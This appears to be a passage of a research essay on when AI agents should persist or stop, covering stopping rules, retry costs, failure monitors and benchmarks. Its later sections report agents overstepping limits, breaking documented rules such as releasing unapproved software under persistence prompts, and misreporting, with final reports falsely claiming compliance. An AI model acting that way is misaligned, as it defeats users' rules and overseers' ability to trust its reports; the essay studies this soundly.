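These sources indicate that ability at a fixed working time grew a lot, at least from September 2025 to April 2026, and that extra hours add some further gain. They aren't enough to estimate what percentage of METR's trend comes from persistence. METR doesn't report how long agents take on its tasks, because this varies greatly with the provider and the set-up. It limits tokens and time in its runs and checks whether a model had enough tokens, so an obvious shortage of budget is a less likely explanation for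 older models' low horizons. Those models could still have stopped early with budget left.

METR's scoring also leaves out much of the progress agents make by continuing to work. On tasks with continuous scores, METR counts a run as a success only if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. If an agent keeps working and raises its score from 20% to 80% of that threshold, the run still counts as a failure. EdgeBench records such gains, but its scores don't translate into a time horizon.

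A proper experiment would also have to hold the harness fixed. When METR compared its old evaluation software with Inspect on the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 35% shorter in Inspect and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer. The confidence intervals were wide, and these differences are small next to 89-fold growth, but they are large enough to confuse a comparison between two neighboring models.

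The missing experiment would run an older and a newer model on METR's tasks in the same harness, with several token budgets. Whenever an agent tried to stop, the researchers would save its work for scoring and send it a neutral message to continue, without revealing whether the work was correct. Each run would provide one result for the agent's own stopping point and another for the full budget. With the resulting four time horizons, two for each model, the researchers could report how much the extra work lengthened each model's horizon instead of attributing a single share of the growth to persistence. Counting the tokens each model used before it tried to stop would show whether the newer model also chose to work longer.

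It may already be too late to measure how much persistence contributed to part of the trend. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

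## When is it better to stop?

An agent should stop when the expected downsides of another attempt outweigh the expected benefits, or when it could finish only by breaking a rule it has no authority to waive. It usually has to decide without knowing whether the task is possible, so even a sensible decision to stop will sometimes turn out to be wrong.

### A stopping rule

Suppose that finishing the task is worth V, that one more attempt costs c, and that the attempt succeeds with probability p. The attempt then returns pV on average, and the agent should make it as long as

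p × V > c

This is the same comparison as with step penalties in training, except that p now falls with each failure, because a failure is evidence that the task can't be done.

For example, a task may be solvable with probability 0.7, and each attempt may succeed 30% of the time if it is. The first attempt has a chance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. After k failures, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the task is solvable as

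0.7 × 0.7^k / (0.7 × 0.7^k + 0.3)

The first 0.7 is the initial probability that the task is solvable, and 0.7^k is the chance that k attempts at a solvable task all fail. Multiplying the result by 0.3 gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

| Failures so far | Probability that the task is solvable | Chance for the next attempt | Expected return if V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 2.10 |
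| 1 | 0.62 | 0.186 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.160 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.133 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.108 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.085 | 0.85 |

If a success adds 10 points and each attempt subtracts 1, the agent should keep trying until it succeeds or has failed five times. It then makes 3.4 attempts on average and solves the task 58% of the time, for a net gain of about 2.4 points. With a limit of ten attempts, it would solve the task 68% of the time, but the net gain would fall to about 1.5. Continuing after the fifth failure is therefore over-persistence, which training on longer runs may encourage.

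When the agent stops after five failures, there is still a 28% chance that the task is solvable. About 12% of all runs would end with the agent abandoning a solvable task. These runs count as early quitting, but no other policy would do better on average with the same information. The best rate of early quitting is therefore above zero, and a model that never quits early is probably wasting effort on impossible tasks.

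The rule looks only one attempt ahead, which is enough here because the chance of success can only fall. *RetryRoute* (2026) proves a more general version for a service that chooses among several image-editing models. The service should use the option with the lowest cost per expected success, c/p, and stop once that figure reaches the value of a success. The proof assumes that a failure affects only the chances of the option that failed. If a failure also suggests that the request is hard for every option, no fixed ranking is best in general. In one example from the paper, the ranking is worth 0.514 per request, while a planner that uses all the failures so far gets 0.560.

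Looking only one step ahead can also make an agent stop too soon. Suppose that after five failures, the agent could read a long log at a cost of 1. Reading alone has no chance of fixing the bug. But if it raised the next attempt's chance of success to 0.4, the reading and the attempt together would cost 2 and return 4. The agent should therefore apply the rule to whole plans rather than single steps.

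### Dropping an approach but not the task

Under the same rule, an agent should sometimes abandon an approach but keep working on the task. FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025) describes two early cases with web research agents from OpenAI and Perplexity.

In one task, the agents had to find the original source of a claim about a shortage of cybersecurity workers. The claim cited data from a site called CyberSeek. OpenAI's agent couldn't read the site's interactive map, so it gave up and answered that the claim was its own source. Perplexity's agent took many more steps and found the right answer, Lightcast, a supplier of data on job postings. Persisting was right because being unable to read a page is weak evidence that no answer exists, and the answer OpenAI's agent gave was worthless.

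In the other, the agents had to find Our World in Data's figure for excess deaths per million people in the UK by the end of 2023. Perplexity's agent ran variants of one search six times and kept finding the same four or five sources. Any of them could have led it to the answer if it had read the interactive graph or found the dataset behind it. OpenAI's agent noticed that it could look through posts by the site's authors, but didn't do so. Both agents got the answer wrong. They needed to adapt, because a sixth similar search was very unlikely to succeed and opening the dataset had a good chance of working.

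FutureSearch chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show how often either mistake occurs, but they illustrate why telling an agent to keep going isn't enough. That instruction would have helped OpenAI's agent with the first question, but Perplexity's agent was already persisting with the second.

Sometimes a fresh start is the better approach. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context and affect the next ones. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with p₁, so the chance of success within K attempts is

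p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = 0.3 and each later one with probability p₁ = 0.15, at least one of five attempts succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 83% if every attempt were as good as the first. An agent with a cluttered context might therefore be right to stop where an agent with a clean one should continue. But an agent can also learn from its failures, as in EdgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.8 did better in continuous runs than in repeated fresh ones.

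### What retries cost on real tasks

The worked example uses invented numbers, but recorded runs show a similar decline. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used four runs by an OpenHands agent with GPT-5 on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. He arranged the runs in different orders and stopped each sequence at the first success. The third column below is calculated from his completion rates.

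| Attempt | Tasks solved so far | Chance of solving a task that is still unsolved | Cost per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 60% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 16% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 7% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 5% | $10.14 |

Each attempt started from a clean copy of the task, so the agent didn't get worse between attempts. Its chances fell because the tasks it finds easy tend to be solved first, which leaves mostly hard ones. A user who would pay $5 for a solved task should allow two attempts, and one who would pay $8 should allow three. The average cost per solved task is misleading here because it is only $1.32 with up to four attempts, even though the additional tasks solved on the fourth attempt cost about $10 each.

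These figures assume that a verifier checks each attempt immediately and that the agent learns nothing from its failures. An agent that read the failed tests might do better on later attempts. The best limit on attempts also depends on the type of task. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the average cost per solved task by 90% for this agent, but by only 24% on a set of airline and telecom customer-service tasks.

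### Predicting failure during a run

A harness could save more by stopping a bad run early. The abort system that Ruan and colleagues published in July 2026 checks the model's internal activations after each of the first six rounds, with a separate threshold for each check.

The user sets a target for the share of successful runs to keep, and the six checks together have to meet it. Setting each check to that target wouldn't work, because their mistakes add up. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs might together pass as few as 96%. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most while meeting the target.

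The experiments used three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two text environments. In TextCraft the agent crafts an item from recipes in up to 20 rounds, and in WebShop it buys a product in up to 10. Each combination of model and environment had 800 recorded runs. The system saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the generated tokens with a target of 90%, and between 13.6% and 45.0% with a target of 95%. When its predictions were weak, it aborted few runs, so it saved few tokens and did little harm.

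Stopping runs early is worthwhile only if it saves more than the lost successes are worth. Suppose that half of 100 runs would succeed and that a success is worth as much as ten average runs cost. In the best case, the 90% target saves the cost of 60 runs but loses five successes, worth 50 runs. The 95% target saves the cost of 45 runs and loses successes worth 25, so the more cautious setting gains more. If a success were worth 20 runs, both settings would lose money.

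*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) reported that early signs of uncertainty barely predict failure in long research runs. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered 646 questions from three benchmarks, with eight runs per question and up to 80 tool calls per run. At every step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated four measures of uncertainty from its token probabilities.

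They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random successful run above a random failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No signal averaged more than 0.60 halfway through the runs, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. At the end, the agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85.

Li and colleagues explain this by path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search for another. They found explicit changes of direction in 87% of runs on the BrowseComp benchmark, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it later abandons is a poor predictor of whether its final answer is correct. The explanation is plausible, and confidence did predict success better after the last switch than before it. However, the agent also has more evidence later in the run, which could produce some of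 this pattern.

### Do these results conflict?

The July and August results are compatible because they involve different signals and tasks. Ruan and colleagues read the model's activations, while Li and colleagues used stated confidence and token probabilities. When Ruan and colleagues limited their system to observable behavior and token probabilities, it was barely better than chance in the first round. With one model in WebShop, that version saved 9.9% of tokens at the 95% target, compared with 41.6% using activations. Both studies found that signals available from outside the model are weak early on.

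The runs also differed in length and in how easily the agent could change direction. A research agent can drop a search without consequences, but a coding agent's changes to files remain when it tries something else. Li and colleagues found that stated confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, with scores of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. *AgentStop* (2026) found that token probabilities gave scores of 0.6 to 0.7 within the first few steps of question-answering runs by a 30-billion-parameter model, but were useless for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. So the August finding shouldn't be applied to all agents. The savings on short tasks with small models also don't show that reading activations would work in long research runs, which neither study tested.

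### A hard task or a bad attempt?

A monitor that only detects hard tasks can appear to predict failure. Ruan and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on different tasks, so the classifiers couldn't simply memorize which tasks agents fail. But their scores compare runs on different tasks, so a classifier could still score well by detecting which unfamiliar tasks look hard.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, separated these possibilities using 147,002 recorded coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, their monitor scored 0.61 on runs from all tasks in the largest dataset, but about 0.50 when they compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task. A small language model trained to tell such attempts apart did no better. In 88% of the runs in that dataset, the agent had already run a test, so the low scores weren't because the agents had hardly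 started.

If an attempt has gone wrong, a new one may succeed, but if the task is too hard, a new attempt will probably fail too, and the agent should stop or hand the task to someone more capable. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated a harness that aborted the less promising half of the runs at 20,000 tokens and started over, with a total limit of 75,000 tokens. Restarting solved fewer tasks than letting the runs continue in all four of their settings, by 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings, limits and thresholds they tried.

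A restart throws away finished work, which is part of the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system that kept the code edits from aborted runs and raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%. When runs restarted without the edits, the share reached only 66.8%.

Li and colleagues recommend restarting research agents only after a run has ended with low confidence. Confidence is a much better signal at that point, and restarting doesn't discard an unfinished run. They also told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. This worked better than making the agent pause and reconsider mid-run, with similar numbers of steps.

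### When a monitor pays for itself

Even when a monitor is accurate, the successes lost by stopping runs early can outweigh the savings. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read a coding agent's last three actions and their results, and to stop the run if failure looked likely. The table shows three of their four tests. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much a solved task can be worth before the lost successes outweigh the savings.

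| Benchmark and agent | Cost per solved task | Successes kept | The monitor pays if a solved task is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.5 times its usual cost |
| SWE-bench Pro subset, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 1.6 times its usual cost |
| SWE-bench Pro subset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 4.3 times its usual cost |

The 24.2% saving is much larger than the 4.5% saving, but it comes from a monitor that stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Users would be better off without the monitor if they value a fixed bug at more than 1.6 times the cost of the agent's work, as many presumably do. In the fourth test, the monitor stopped no runs and raised the cost by 0.2%.

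Liang and colleagues also tested large models as monitors. Claude Opus 5 best predicted which Sonnet runs on SWE-bench Verified would fail, but its checks cost $127 and raised the cost per solved task by about a third.

Having the agent itself judge when to stop could take less compute than running a separate judge. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a harness that stops a run when the model predicts that it can't finish. This saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

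An agent may recognize a dead end and still not stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that recognized useless search results but rarely stopped because of them. Even when the researchers told the models the stopping rule and gave them a running count of useless results, only one model followed the rule, and only partly. The rule worked only when the harness enforced it. Larger models may be better at acting on their judgments.

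### When finishing would break a rule

The stopping rule so far treats failure as a waste of resources. But an agent may also find that it can finish only by doing something forbidden. The rule should then use the probability of success by permitted means. If that is zero, the agent should stop, no matter how valuable the goal is.

Two studies from NAVER AI Lab in November 2026 tested whether persistence makes agents less likely to stop in this situation. In one, Lee and colleagues, whose re-prompts improved solutions to solvable problems, also gave agents three office tasks in which they couldn't fully carry out the instruction without breaking a documented rule. One instruction was to release software that hadn't been approved. Across four models, adding the re-prompts and the line about not stopping raised the share of runs that broke a rule from 29.2% to 58.3%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only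 commercial model, the share rose from zero to 27.1%.

In further conditions, a scripted user replied whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The table shows the results for the three open models, with 144 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harness, no user | 38.9% |
| Added persistence, no user | 68.8% |
| Added persistence, user expresses trust and delegates | 65.3% |
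| Added persistence, user agrees | 48.6% |
| Added persistence, user gives no response | 47.2% |
| Added persistence, user asks for reasons | 41.7% |

A user who asked for reasons brought the rate down close to its level without the added persistence. These questions didn't lower the agents' scores on the solvable problems. However, the questions may explain only part of the improvement. A user who gave no response was also associated with a much lower rate than no user, perhaps because these runs also paused for approval before the agent's first change to a file or database. The rates with the silent user and the questioning user differed by 5.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. There is much stronger evidence that asking for reasons is safer than telling the agent to handle everything.

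Asking every user to question an agent for hours is also impractical. The researchers tried telling agents to keep a running note of each decision and its basis, with no user present. Across three models, this lowered the rate of rule-breaking from 51.4% to 35.4%, but one of the models kept the notes and still broke rules just as often as before.

### Unfinished-Bench

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on a wider range of tasks in *Unfinished-Bench*, using 97 scenarios spread over seven fictional organizations. In each scenario, a rule kept the best permitted result slightly short of the goal. The rule appeared either in an internal document that the agent would read or in the user's instructions.

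| | Without added persistence | With added persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke a documented rule | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Runs that broke a rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Median tool calls per run | 22 | 41 |

The rule's location had a larger effect than persistence. Moving the rule from the user's instructions to a document added 27.5 percentage points without added persistence. Persistence added 11.4 points when the rule was in a document and 3.8 when it was in the instructions. Someone who delegates a task can therefore reduce the risk considerably by putting the important rules in the request.

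The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of cases where an agent with added persistence violated a documented rule, the rule had appeared in its context before it first used one of the organization's work tools. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had also written the rule in their reasoning. They most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding it.

In half of the cases where an agent broke a rule only with added persistence, it did so before any re-prompt arrived, so the re-prompts can explain at most half of the added violations. A harness designer can't remove the risk by turning the re-prompts off, because the instructions at the start also contribute. When the harness sent a notice without an instruction to continue, violations usually stayed close to the level without added persistence.

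OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The rise from 22 to 41 tool calls is consistent with this, although the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of more opportunities from that of a greater willingness to break rules. Lee and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents trained to persist turned to unauthorized methods on evaluation tasks they couldn't solve.

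The two NAVER studies have the same four authors and use versions of the same agent software, so they don't independently confirm each other. In both, persistence came from prompts and re-prompts, so neither shows what happens when training makes a model persistent. Both used tasks in which the only way to comply was to stop short of the goal. In Unfinished-Bench, the agent couldn't contact the people who could approve an exception. The results therefore show how agents behave when the rules conflict with the goal, not how often they break rules in ordinary work.

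### What to report when stopping

A well-judged stop includes an accurate report of what the agent did, what it didn't do and why. If the agent falsely claims to have finished, the user won't know that anything remains to be done, even if the agent was right to stop when it did.

The reports in Unfinished-Bench show that users can't take this accuracy for granted. In a sample of 178 runs in which agents broke a rule with added persistence, 60 final reports falsely said that the agent had complied. Another 49 described the action without saying that it broke a rule, and 67 disclosed the violation. These aren't overall rates, because the sample took a limited number of runs from each model, but they show why users shouldn't rely on an agent's report alone when they can check it with logs or a verifier.

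Agents that stopped usually gave a clear reason. On the same tasks without added persistence, the agent cited the rule or the missing approval in 88% of the sampled runs. A user who knows the reason can get the approval, change the goal or accept a partial result.

The report should also describe the approaches that failed and the state of the work. Otherwise the next attempt may repeat those mistakes or discard useful changes, which is partly why the simulated restarts were so wasteful. For example, if the third auth.ts test needs a missing database password, the agent should also report that the other two tests pass, that it hasn't changed the third, and that it can continue once the user provides the password.
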